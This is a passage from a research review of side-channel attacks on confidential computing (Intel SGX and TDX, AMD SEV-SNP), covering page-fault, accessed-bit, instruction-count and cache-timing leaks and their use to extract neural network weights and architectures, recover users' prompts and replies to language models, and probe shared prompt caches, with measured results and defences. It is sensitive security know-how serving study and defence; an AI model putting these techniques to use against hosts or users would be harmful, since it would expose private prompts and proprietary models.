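Each page-table entry contains an "accessed" bit, which the processor sets when it uses the entry, and a "dirty" bit, which it sets when the program first writes to the page. Operating systems use these bits to decide which pages to move to disk. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues confirmed in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (2017) that the processor also sets them for enclaves. The host can therefore see that an enclave has used a page even when no fault occurs. This was a serious problem for several defences of the time, which worked by hiding faults from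 the host.

The dirty bit distinguishes writes from reads. Suppose a program reads a value and then, depending on a secret, either overwrites it or reads it again. Both outcomes use the same page, but only the overwrite sets the dirty bit. A host that uses page faults can make the same distinction by forbidding writes to the page, so the status bits mainly help the host avoid detection.

An accessed bit shows that the program has used a page since the host last cleared the bit, but not when, how often, or in what order relative to other pages. The TLB hides repeated accesses, because the processor updates the bit only when it consults the page table. Van Bulck and colleagues therefore interrupted the enclave whenever it touched a chosen page, which also emptied the TLB, and noted which other pages it had used since the previous interruption. The interruptions came late. In one test, the enclave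 executed an average of about 430 trivial instructions after touching the chosen page, which was enough time to visit several other pages in an unknown order.

Even this imprecise record was enough to recover a complete 512-bit session key from the cryptographic library Libgcrypt, with about 40,000 to 60,000 interruptions depending on the version. Hiding the status bits from the host would not have prevented the leak, because Van Bulck and colleagues also showed a variant of the attack that used cache timing to detect when the processor read the page table itself. Eight page-table entries share a cache line, so this method could only distinguish blocks of eight pages, or 32 kilobytes, but it still recovered 485 of the 512 bits in a single run.

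An attack need not cause an unusual number of interruptions. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared methods of recovering the same kind of 512-bit key. The page-fault method caused 71,000 interruptions, and the accessed-bit method caused 33,000. Also timing how long the program took to get from one page to another reduced the number to 1,300. The program's normal operation already caused thousands, so a defence that only counted interruptions would probably have missed the timing attack.

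### Counting the instructions on each page

The second extension reveals much of what happens between page changes. An operating system uses timer interrupts to divide the processor's time among programs, and researchers had already found that a host could use them to stop an enclave after every instruction. *CopyCat* (Moghimi, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2020) showed that counting these interruptions gives the number of instructions executed. Combining this count with the accessed bits produces an instruction-level page trace, which shows how many instructions the program executed on each page and which of those instructions touched another page.

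Moghimi and colleagues demonstrated the difference between page-fault and instruction-level traces on a branch that a programmer had balanced so that both outcomes called the same function. The compiler had produced one more instruction for one outcome than for the other. If P is the branch's page, S the page with the program's working data and F the function's page, a host using page faults sees P, S, F for both outcomes. A cache-timing observer could not distinguish them either, because the code for both fits in one cache line. The instruction-level trace is P, P, S, F for one outcome and P, P, P, S, F for the other.

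Instruction counts also expose the string-length loop. Suppose that each pass takes four instructions, one of which reads a character, and that the program needs one extra pass to detect the end of the string. With the loop on page C and the string on page D, the records for two strings would be:

| Record | String of 3 characters | String of 5 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | C, D | C, D |
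| Status bits, checked once at the end | C and D used, neither written | C and D used, neither written |
| Instruction-level page trace | 16 instructions on C, 4 of them reading D | 24 instructions on C, 6 of them reading D |

The instruction counts are as reliable as the page faults. Moghimi and colleagues counted several million instructions without error. Modern processors merge some adjacent pairs of instructions, which lowers the count, but they merge the same pairs each time the program follows a given path.

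The instruction-level page trace still reveals much less than a full address trace, because it gives no positions within a page. Two outcomes look identical if they take the same number of instructions and touch the same pages at the same points. For example, if each entry in a lookup table is 64 bytes long, a page holds 64 entries, and reading any of them takes one instruction and touches the same page. Counting instructions is therefore a good way to learn which branch a program took, but it reveals little about which table entry the program read.

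Intel acknowledged the leak and repeated its advice that enclave developers write oblivious code. It has since added AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave prevent a host from stepping through it one instruction at a time. However, Vanoverloop and colleagues point out that page faults remain visible.

### From branches to weights

In a study presented in October 2025, Spielman and colleagues used instruction-level page traces to recover a neural network's weights. Someone who knows the weights can use a branch to learn about the input, and someone who chooses the input can use the same branch to learn about the weights. If a neuron passes its weighted sum to the exponential from Intel's SGX library, a sum above about 88.72 triggers the early return. For a neuron with 11 inputs, an attacker who sees that return learns that

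w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + b > 88.72

where the attacker chose every x and only the weights (the w's) and the bias b are unknown. If the routine takes a different path, the attacker learns a different inequality.

A neuron with a single weight and no bias shows how such inequalities limit a weight's possible values. If an input of 400 leads to the early return, the weight is greater than 88.72/400, or about 0.222. If an input of 300 does not, the weight is at most 88.72/300, or about 0.296. More observations can narrow this range. With 11 weights and a bias, each inequality rules out part of a 12-dimensional space, so the attacker needs observations from many combinations of inputs.

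The main target was a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs, running in an SGX enclave under TensorFlow Lite Micro. Its first layer has 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, or 1,200 parameters in total. The network calls the exponential routine once for each neuron, in a fixed order, and the routine is on a different page from the code that calls it. Page faults alone would show only the program switching between the two pages. The number of instructions in each visit shows which path the routine took, so a single run gives the attacker one observation about every neuron in the layer.

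Spielman and colleagues compared the recovered parameters with the true ones:

| Queries per parameter | Average error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0080 | 4.50 |
| 55 | 0.00042 | 0.147 |

Spielman and colleagues describe the average at 20 queries as an error of less than 1%, and note that many models still work well after their weights have been rounded to 8-bit integers. The maximum errors are a bigger problem for an attacker. The paper prints the weights of only one neuron, and these range in size from about 0.08 to 0.29, so an error of 4.50 would make a parameter useless. Even at 55 queries, the worst error is about as large as a typical weight in that neuron, if the figures are absolute differences. Queries beyond about 30 hardly helped. The researchers suspect that limited numerical precision causes the worst errors, particularly for neurons with very small weights. In one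 test, collecting three more sets of observations per neuron than necessary reduced the maximum error by 28%.

### Deeper layers

The attack on the insurance network stopped at the first layer. Judging by their sizes, the other two layers contain another 1,021 parameters, so the attack covered slightly more than half of the network's parameters.

Spielman and colleagues went further with a smaller network that multiplies two numbers. It has a layer of four sigmoid neurons, a layer of eight, and a single output neuron. They recovered the first layer with a maximum error of 0.00035. They could not solve for the parameters of the second layer's first neuron, even with 35 sets of constraints on five unknowns, because the constraints left the signs undetermined.

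The signs are missing because an attacker can tell whether a sum is positive or negative only when the exponential routine's result is too large or too small to represent. The attacker can cause this in the first layer by sending very large inputs. The second layer receives the outputs of sigmoid neurons, which always lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker usually cannot make its sums large enough. How much of a deeper layer leaks therefore depends on the activation functions and weights of the layers before it.

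Spielman and colleagues suggest completing the extraction by training the missing layers on the model's own answers, but they did not test this. They also compared their attack with an older method that copies a model from its answers alone and needed about 100 queries per parameter. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) improves on that method, recovering weights and biases purely by querying the model, for many activation functions including sigmoid and GELU. The side-channel attack still has the advantage of not requiring the model's answers.

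### What the weight-recovery attack requires

The attacker must control the host, which rules out an ordinary co-tenant. It must also know the enclave's code and the network's architecture to match instruction counts to paths through the exponential routine. Spielman and colleagues consider this realistic because SGX does not normally keep an enclave's code secret.

The requirement that the attacker choose inputs freely is harder to meet. The attack sends numbers far outside the range of a realistic insurance application, and a service that rescaled or rounded its inputs would block the fast version. Users of a language model have even less freedom because they choose tokens, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers before the first layer, so they cannot make one input a thousand times larger.

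The number of queries grows with the size of the layer. By the paper's formula, recovering 12 parameters for each of 100 neurons takes 24,000 runs at 20 queries per parameter and 66,000 at 55, plus a smaller number of preliminary runs. A published log shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds, or about two thirds of a second each. At that rate, 66,000 runs would take roughly 12 hours. A service that limited or monitored its customers' queries could make the attack much harder.

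Spielman and colleagues left for future work both convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and their survey found fewer leaks in the larger frameworks. The study is therefore good evidence that a host can extract precise weights from a small network in an enclave, but weak evidence that the weights of a large language model are at risk. The 2015 attacks on text are closer to what the host of such a model might attempt, because they needed only one run and no specially chosen inputs.

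Spielman and colleagues note that other researchers have tracked pages and stepped through programs one instruction at a time on AMD SEV and Intel TDX, so the risk extends beyond SGX.

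## What cache timing reveals

A page fault shows the host which page a program used, but not where in the page. Cache timing can narrow the location to 64 bytes, and some variants need no control over the operating system. But the record is noisy, with some accesses missing and others out of order. Researchers have used cache timing to recover the layout of neural networks and, since 2025, much of the text that people exchange with language models on their own computers.

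### Lines and sets

A read is a hit if the data is already in the processor's cache and a miss if it has to come from the memory chips, which takes roughly ten times as long. Programs on the same processor compete for cache space, so one program's activity affects how long another program's reads take. An observer can exploit this in two main ways, which differ in how precisely they identify the memory address accessed.

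The more precise method, called Flush+Reload, works only if the observer and the target share memory. This happens when both use the same file or software library and the operating system keeps a single copy of it. The observer removes a shared line from the cache, waits, and times its own read of that line. A fast read means the target used the line in the meantime.

The other method, Prime+Probe, needs no shared memory. A cache is divided into small compartments called sets, and each line of memory can go into only one of them. The observer fills a set with its own data, waits, and then times how long that data takes to read. A slow read means another program has used the set and pushed out some of the observer's data. The observer learns which set the program used, but not which line.

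A typical first-level cache has 64 sets, and a line's set is the remainder after dividing the line's number by 64. Three addresses from the earlier example show the effect:

| Address read | Page | Cache line | First-level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,680 | 5 | 323 | 3 |
| 37,000 | 9 | 578 | 2 |
| 37,100 | 9 | 579 | 3 |

The second and third addresses have the same page number, and the first and third have the same set number. Because a page also holds 64 lines, the set number is the line's position within its page. It therefore reveals part of the address that a page fault hides, but not the page number. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, more than 100 million addresses can map to one set.

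An observer must share a core with the target to measure the first-level cache. Many processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two programs on one core at the same time. An observer on another core can still measure the larger cache that the cores share, but it has far more sets, which take longer to check.

### Errors, order and privileges

Cache timing is much noisier than the page-fault record. In the first-level cache, a hit and a miss may differ by only a few processor cycles. Other programs use the same cache sets, and the processor prefetches data that the program may need, so the program can appear to have used a line that it never touched. The observer can also miss a line that the program did use if other data pushes it out of the cache before the observer checks. A private conversation usually happens only once, so the observer cannot average out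 these errors over repeated runs.

Cache timing also loses some of the order of memory accesses, whereas page faults arrive in order. Each timing measurement covers everything since the previous one, so it does not show which of two cache lines the program used first, or whether it used one of them repeatedly.

The main advantage of cache timing is that an ordinary program can measure it. A host can too, and can use page-level events to decide when to measure, as Hornetz and colleagues did with the tokenizer under Intel TDX.

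### The shape of a network

The first cache attacks on neural networks recovered architectures rather than weights or inputs. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) exploited the way mathematical libraries multiply large matrices. The libraries divide each matrix into blocks that fit in the cache and repeat the same code for every block. An observer who counts the repetitions can estimate the sizes of the matrices and, from them, the sizes of the layers.

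In a convolutional layer, for example, one matrix has D × R² rows, where D is the number of channels from the previous layer and R is the width of the filter. If the observer counts 576 rows and knows that the previous layer has 64 channels, then R² = 576/64 = 9, so the filter is three numbers wide. For small matrices, the method gave only a range of sizes. Yan and colleagues narrowed these ranges by requiring each layer's output to fit the next layer's input.

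VGG-16 is an image network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. With 32 possible filter counts and 11 possible filter sizes, each convolutional layer has 352 options, and there are more than 10³⁵ possible networks overall. The attack reduced the possible networks to 16 with one mathematical library and 64 with another. For the more complicated ResNet-50, it left 512 and 6,144 candidates, respectively. An attacker would still have to train these candidates to find the right one, which could take hours or days for each.

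The weights stayed hidden, because they do not affect which addresses a matrix multiplication uses.

Some services use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they ran a particular model correctly without revealing the model. Cache timing can still leak the architecture because the work of producing a proof depends on it, even though the proof itself reveals nothing. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spy program that shared a processor with the program producing the proofs, but had no shared memory or special privileges. From single recordings of VGG-16 and a smaller ResNet, the spy program identified 98.6% of the operations and 93.2% of their settings, such as filter sizes. It recovered the ResNet's complete layout in 50 of 60 trials.

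These accuracies depend on a database of known operations, which Deng and colleagues compared with each recording. The database already contained between 92% and 97% of the configurations in the target networks. They identified 86.7% of the operations from the cache evidence alone, and reached the higher accuracies by rejecting combinations that could not form a working network. An unusual architecture would probably be harder to recover. They proposed a defence that makes layers of similar shape behave identically, which added 53% to the total running time of a prototype.

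### Prompts from the embedding table

Language models leak more than their shape because they look up text in tables. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model begins processing a token by reading its row. A row usually spans many cache lines, so an observer who can recognise a single line can tell which token the model read.

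Gao and colleagues studied models that people run on their own computers. They assumed that the victim had installed a spy program that looked harmless. The spy program had no special privileges and sent nothing to the model, but it could open the model file. The operating system kept one copy of that file in memory for both the spy program and the program running the model, which made Flush+Reload possible.

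The spy could recover both prompts and replies because a language model looks up every input token in its embedding table, and each token it generates becomes input for the next. The model looks up generated tokens one at a time, so the spy sees them in order. It processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so their lookups overlap and the order is lost. A prompt of 24 different tokens, about the average length in the main tests, could be arranged in 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, ways.

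Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct errors in the replies and another to put the prompts back in order. They scored the results by how closely the characters matched the original and by cosine similarity, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning:

| | Replies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 165 | 24 |
| Average character match | 94.8% | 82.7% |
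| Worst character match for any model and dataset | 87.7% | 32.2% |
| Average similarity in meaning | 98.7% | 98.0% |

The worst result for prompts came from a dataset with prompts of about 200 tokens, which have far more possible orders. The similarity in meaning was still 92.1%, but in a separate test, a language model reached 91.5% from the recovered reply alone. Adding the prompt tokens raised this to 96.9%. A reply often reveals what the question was about, so the character match is a better measure of what the cache contributed. It rose from 55.2% to 76.2% in the same test.

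The attack also requires the embedding lookup to run on the main processor, even if a GPU does the rest. Gao and colleagues describe this as the default in common software for running models locally. Their attack worked on all ten programs they tried when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when it used a GPU. The tenth looked up embeddings on the GPU. Weiss and colleagues consider the requirement more restrictive than Gao and colleagues do, because the embedding table commonly stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there.

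Preventing the programs from sharing the model file would stop this form of the attack, unless the operating system merges identical pages. Gao and colleagues found that without sharing, loading was 17% slower and, when several copies of the model ran at once, memory use rose by nearly a third.

### Replies from the decoding table

Weiss and colleagues found a leak that remains when the model runs entirely on a GPU. It occurs in detokenization, the final step, which turns the model's numbered tokens back into text. The main processor looks up each token's text in a decoding table, usually as soon as the model generates the token, so the lookups follow the order of the reply. They reveal nothing directly about the prompt.

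The decoding table is in the program's private memory, so the researchers could not monitor its individual lines and used Prime+Probe on the 64 sets of the first-level cache. They also used Flush+Reload on the software library's shared code to detect when a lookup was about to happen, which excluded much of the unrelated activity.

If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens were spread evenly over 64 cache sets, each set would correspond to 500 tokens, or 2,000 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Knowing the set gives at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while identifying one token among 32,000 takes about 15 bits. In practice, a classifier using a single recording identified the right token less than 1% of the time.

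Weiss and colleagues got around this by identifying groups of tokens instead of individual ones. They sorted tokens with similar cache patterns into 64 groups and turned each reply into a sequence of group labels. A language model then translated the sequence into text. Although many words could fit each label, a long sequence narrowed the choices because the words also had to form sentences.

A second language model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. Across two machines, two software libraries and two target models, it accepted 57% to 87% of complete replies in general conversations, 60% to 93% in medical consultations, and 49% to 96% of programming answers. As expected, the target model with the larger vocabulary was harder to attack in nearly every setting.

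These figures probably overstate the practical threat. For most tests, the researchers recorded the lookup of each token separately and then matched the recordings to existing texts. When they attacked a running copy of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the success rate for the opening of a reply was 30%, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test. The success rate was also lower on a newer processor. In addition, the judge could be lenient. It accepted one reconstruction that changed a sentence about the symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi.

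The two attacks on language models make different assumptions:

| | Embedding table (Gao and colleagues) | Decoding table (Weiss and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text recovered | prompts and replies | replies |
| Order of tokens | kept for replies, lost for prompts | kept |
| Precision | one cache line | one set of the first-level cache |
| Memory shared with the target | the model file | the code of a software library |
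| Same core as the target | not needed | needed |
| Own queries to the model | not needed | needed, to learn each token's pattern |

The learned patterns work only until the model's program restarts, because the table then occupies different addresses. But relearning them is quick. Weiss and colleagues needed about 250 specially chosen queries, or 7,650 ordinary ones, to get most of the possible accuracy.

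Neither study attacked a cloud service. A co-tenant in a separate confidential virtual machine would not share the model file or the library's code with the target. If the provider also keeps customers on separate cores, the co-tenant cannot access the target's first-level cache either. The studies are strong evidence that table lookups leak text, but they apply most directly to personal computers and shared workstations.

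### What the language model adds

Both teams used language models to repair their recordings, but relied on them to very different degrees. In the embedding study, the cache recording already contained most of a reply, and removing the repair model lowered the average character match for replies by 10.3 percentage points. The repair model had learned that real tokens arrive at regular intervals while false ones appear at random. Without this timing information, it produced slightly worse results than no repair. For prompts, removing the model lowered the match by 46.4 points, because only the model could restore the token order.

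In the decoding study, the cache provided only a rough clue about each word, and the language model generated almost all of the wording. Such a model tends to produce common phrases, so incorrect reconstructions can be as fluent as correct ones. This matters most for names, numbers and passwords, which are hard to predict from context. Gao and colleagues could recover some unusual strings, including the name "freddy krueger", because their recordings identified tokens directly.

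### A different cache in the serving software

AI services also use a prompt cache, which is unrelated to the processor's cache. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Serving software can store these numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, called a prefix, so the reply starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the wait for the first token of a reply with a prefix of 2,119 tokens as 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was already stored.

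If users share the prompt cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same prefix. A client can detect this over the network, without running anything on the server's hardware.

The reply time reveals the outcome of one coarse branch in the serving software, which compares the new prompt with stored prefixes and either reuses the stored numbers or has the model compute them. Yan and Zhang (2026) calculate in *Mirage* that the hit-or-miss answer carries at most one bit. The length of the delay can also show how much of the prompt matched, which adds at most log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The signal depends on whether two pieces of text match, not on the values of the weights or which neurons are active, so the client has to guess the text before the server can confirm it.

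Prompts that follow a known form are easier to guess than free text. Many servers match prompts in blocks of 16 tokens. Addagada calculates that with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possibilities. But a client that knows the template of a banking request may need only one query to check whether a particular account number appeared in it. Larger blocks make unknown prompts harder to reconstruct, but do not prevent a client from confirming a good guess.

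Confirmation also becomes less reliable on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the ratio of the gap between average hit and miss times to their typical spread. This ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two simulated users began sending requests, and adding more users made little difference. On a model split across two GPUs, it fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Attacks tested on quiet servers may therefore look more reliable than they would be in practice, though Abu Bakar does not regard traffic as a defence.

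### Separating users and hiding hits

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests from the autumn of 2024 that detected prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of those eight shared the cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly and found that all three kept caches separate between accounts by the end of 2025. Customers of OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, still shared caches at these providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider by default, so the providers treated all its customers as one user. Timing revealed the sharing at Fireworks. At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence was the count of cached tokens in the provider's reply, so hiding the timing would not have been enough to conceal it. Only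 4.8% of the cross-account requests to OpenAI showed sharing.

Fahey proposes that gateways pass on an identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. Customers can already restore the separation by giving OpenRouter their own provider credentials.

Full separation makes the server process the same text again for each user. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that this lengthened the wait for the first token by 8% to 39% for a model with 70 billion parameters. They reduce the delay by sharing only text that an automatic classifier labels harmless, but a mistake by the classifier can expose a secret. Addagada suggests sharing the common opening of a template and separating users from the point where their prompts differ. Addagada estimates that this could keep 93%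 of the time saved by sharing, though the tests of the defence were simulations.

Yan and Zhang keep the cache shared but hide the hits. Their system, Mirage, checks for users who try many different continuations of the same sensitive prefix. It then delays the replies so that hits take as long as misses, while the GPU does other work. In one attack, the client tried to identify a private word from 467 candidates. Without a defence, it succeeded in 92% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters but only 6% on one with 1.8 billion, because larger models take longer to process a prefix, which makes the time difference between hits and misses clearer. Mirage reduced both figures to 0.2% or less and kept the wait for ordinary public requests within 1.5% of normal.

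By default, Mirage does not delay the first guess, so that a legitimate user's first request stays fast. A single guess is little help in recovering a long unknown text, but it may be enough for a client to confirm a particular account number. A provider can delay the first request too, but in Yan and Zhang's test this increased a legitimate user's wait from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

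## Page faults and cache probing combined

A host that records both page faults and cache timing can nearly reconstruct the full address trace at 64-byte resolution. In 2026, researchers used this combination to recover users' prompts to language models running inside Intel TDX. They recovered more than half of the prompts with no wrong characters.

### Page number plus position

Combining the two records identifies the cache line, because page faults give the page and the first-level cache set gives the line's position within it. For address 20,680 from the earlier example, page 5 and set 3 together identify line 5 × 64 + 3 = 323. The page number alone leaves 64 possible lines, and the set number alone leaves one possible line on every page in memory.

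The host can also use page faults to decide when to check the cache. The program stops at each fault, so the host can check before other activity erases the evidence of what the program accessed, and the host knows which page the program was just using.

Suppose a program reads 20,680, then 37,000, 37,100 and 37,000 again, and finally 20,680. Leaving aside the program's own instructions, ideal observers would record:

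| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Page faults | pages 5, 9, 5 |
| First-level cache sets, checked once at the end | sets 2 and 3 |
| Page faults, with a cache check at each page change | line 323; lines 578 and 579; line 323 |
| Every cache line in order | 323, 578, 579, 578, 323 |

The combined record does not show which line on page 9 the program accessed first, or that it read one of the lines twice. It also does not show where in a line each access fell. These gaps matter most for a loop that stays on one page, and least for a program that changes pages between secret-dependent accesses.

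### Early combinations

Wang and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attacker could learn more by combining memory side channels than by using any one alone. They compared the channels on SGX by how much protected memory a single observation could refer to. With 128 megabytes of protected memory, activity in one of the 64 first-level cache sets could come from 128/64 = 2 megabytes of possible addresses. Activity in one set of the largest cache narrowed this to 16 kilobytes, and a page fault narrowed it to 4 kilobytes.

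The attack located memory accesses to within 64 bytes by combining timing of the largest cache with timing of the memory chips, which respond faster when a program returns to a row of memory that is already open. It did not use page faults. In a test on Gap, an algebra program, it detected a particular branch only 14.6% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, so an attacker with a single run would usually miss the branch. The result still weakened the case for Intel's advice to keep sensitive code and data within one page, because the attack could distinguish accesses within a page and slowed the program by only 2%.

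The attack that Hähnel, Cui and Peinado (2017) described in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* was closer to the later attacks. They used the host's control of the machine to make cache timing reliable in a single run, by pausing the target at chosen points, keeping other programs from running and switching off prefetching. They extracted about a hundred times as much information from the image decoder libjpeg as the page-fault attack had.

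Hähnel and colleagues also attacked VC3, a system for processing large datasets inside SGX. Its framework has only 13 pages of code, so an observer who sees only page accesses learns little. They learned the length of each word from timer interrupts and its hash from the cache. The hash is a number computed from the word to determine its place in a table. They then searched a dictionary for words with the same length and hash.

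### What Intel TDX blocks and what it leaves visible

Intel designed TDX with some of these attacks in mind. TDX keeps the host away from ciphertext and the second set of page tables. It also makes a virtual machine advance by an unpredictable number of instructions each time it resumes, which is meant to stop a host from counting instructions as Moghimi and colleagues did on SGX. Researchers have twice found ways around this countermeasure, but Hornetz and colleagues report that the more recent method takes about 3.7 milliseconds per step, so following a million instructions would take about an hour. Intel has announced plans to block this method, and Hornetz and colleagues left it out of their study.

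They found four channels that remained open. One reveals which page the virtual machine is using, and relies on the host's legitimate power to block memory temporarily. The other three work on single cache lines:

- The time that the host's own attempt to read a line takes reveals whether the virtual machine has recently read it, written to it or left it alone.
- A yes-or-no signal reveals whether a line is in the first-level cache. It needs no timer, which makes it almost free of noise, but it works only on the core that the virtual machine was using.
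- An alert reveals the moment at which the virtual machine touches a chosen line.

These channels are more precise than Prime+Probe, but a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 134 million cache lines, far too many to keep checking. TDXRay, the researchers' tracing tool, therefore uses the page-level record to decide which lines to check and when. The researchers demonstrated the channels on three generations of Intel server processors.

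The first test compared the cache-line channels on an old AES implementation known to leak through table lookups. The timer-free signal succeeded in all 1,000 trials after 100 encryptions for each value of the input byte. The timing signal succeeded in 99.4% of trials but needed 2,000 encryptions per value, and the alert succeeded in 97.7% with 5,000. The test recovered only part of the key's first byte, although the abstract describes this as recovering the secret key. The table's 256 entries fill 16 cache lines, so knowing the line still leaves 16 possible values for the byte.

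### Prompts from the tokenizer

The main experiment used llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Its tokenizer keeps the vocabulary in a hash table, which divides the entries into thousands of short lists. A public formula determines which list a piece of text belongs to, and the tokenizer searches that list until it finds the matching entry. In the researchers' example, a search for "Hello" passes the entry for "PAINT" first. Each entry has its own address, so an observer who knows the layout can see where the search stopped and identify the text.

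Page faults alone would leave too many candidate tokens. The 128,256 tokens of Meta's Llama 3.2 occupy 2,175 pages, or about 59 tokens per page. The cache line narrows the candidates to one or a few. If several remain, the entries that the tokenizer passed during its search are often enough to identify the token, because they show which list it was searching.

The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that do not become tokens, such as "se", "ver" and "lease re" for a prompt that begins "Please reverse". The recording contains the whole prompt in readable stretches, surrounded by these fragments. Hornetz and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to extract the prompt.

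They tested 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset on Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, and the tokenizer processed each question only once. To score the similarity between the recovered text and the original, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. One wrong character in a 50-character question gives a similarity of 98%.

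| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Prompts with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Average tokenization time while observed | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The averages include many perfect scores. Excluding those, the average similarity was about 80% for Llama 3.2 and 84% for Gemma 3. The delays were short enough that a user would hardly notice them.

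GPT-5 nano might have corrected some errors while isolating the prompts, and it could have seen the public questions during training. Hornetz and colleagues avoided both problems in a second test by generating 500 fictitious customer profiles and searching the raw recordings for each detail without a language model. They found the exact US Social Security number in 90.8% of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3, and the card number, expiry date and security code together in 79.2% and 93.6%. This is the stronger evidence that the memory trace itself contains the prompt, because invented numbers cannot be guessed from context. Some failures were trivial, such as "Ave/" for "Ave." in an address.

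This attack also preserves the order of the prompt much better than Gao and colleagues' attack on the embedding table does, because the tokenizer searches its lists one at a time.

### What the prompt attack requires

The attacker must control the host and know the model's vocabulary, but does not need to know its weights. Knowing the vocabulary is a modest requirement, because companies often build private models by further training a public one and usually keep its vocabulary. The published attack would fail if a company created its own vocabulary from scratch and kept it secret.

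The attacker must also first locate the vocabulary in the virtual machine's memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 of the attacker's own prompts, and the service ran about ten times slower during that time. The result remains valid until the program restarts. The researchers calculate that a better method would need only about 120 prompts, though each would be longer. Their accuracy figures assume that this preparation has succeeded. They report that it worked almost perfectly for Llama 3.2 but give no equivalent result for Gemma 3.

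The target was a single-core virtual machine running a program written for the experiment, which is much simpler than a commercial service. A large service may tokenize many users' prompts at once on several cores, which would mix their memory accesses. Hornetz and colleagues did not test how well an observer could separate the accesses. They also evaluated only llama.cpp, although they say most tokenizers of the same type work similarly.

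Hornetz and colleagues point out that moving the model to a protected GPU would not stop the attack, because tokenization happens on the main processor beforehand. They notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. As remedies, they built an oblivious lookup table for the tokenizer and proposed hardware changes.

They expect the model's replies to be similarly exposed when the program turns tokens back into text, but did not test this. Weiss and colleagues later attacked that step, which makes the prediction more plausible, although they did not target a confidential virtual machine.

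### Measuring leakage on AMD hardware

Zhang and colleagues combined page and cache records on AMD SEV-SNP, mainly to help developers measure how much their own programs leak. Their open-source tool, SNPeek, records page faults and checks 64 cache sets, one for each line of a page. They used the host's control over the processor's caches to widen the gap between a hit and a miss from about 40 processor cycles to more than 700, which made the cache checks much more reliable.

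SNPeek can also record changes in ciphertext. Because SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic, a host that can read the ciphertext can detect when a 16-byte block has changed. These blocks are smaller than a cache line, but the method only reveals writes that change the data.

Detailed tracing is slow. One test program normally finished in 0.46 milliseconds, but took 0.56 seconds with page-level tracing and 8.67 seconds when the researchers also interrupted it after nearly every instruction. They left this instruction-level tracing out of their evaluation.

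SNPeek trains classifiers on the recordings and scores them by how much they improve on guessing. If a secret has two equally likely values and the classifier picks the right one with probability p, its normalised advantage is

(p − 0.5) / 0.5

When two secrets are equally likely, an attacker who is right half the time scores 0, one who is right 75% of the time scores 0.5, and one who is always right scores 1. When some secrets are more likely than others, the baseline is the best guess possible without the recording, so an attacker gets no credit for simply guessing that someone visited a very popular website.

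One of the programs they tested was a private retrieval service from Google's Project Oak, which lets a user fetch a database record without revealing to the operator which one. In the ordinary version, the pages and cache lines depended on the record, and the number of lines also revealed its size. Zhang and colleagues then tested two protected versions. One scans the whole database for every request, and the other uses an oblivious memory scheme developed for the messaging app Signal. The classifier had to distinguish ten requests for the first record from nine requests for the first and one for the last:

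| Protected version | Advantage from pages alone | Advantage from pages and ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Signal's scheme | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both versions hid the pattern of page accesses almost completely, but the visible ciphertext still revealed the request. An advantage of 0.80 means the classifier was right 90% of the time. Signal designed its scheme for SGX, which does not expose ciphertext in the same way, so the researchers do not claim to have found a weakness in Signal's own service.

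They also examined a program that counts popular websites across many users and adds random noise to protect individuals. In a simplified version, the attacker submitted 99 identical fake entries alongside one real one. It could always tell from the number of page accesses whether the real entry matched the fakes. In a harder test with 1,000 websites, the attacker could always tell whether the user's site was among 301 of interest. Its advantage in identifying the exact site among those 301 fell to 0.44, even though the researchers assumed it knew each site's exact popularity.

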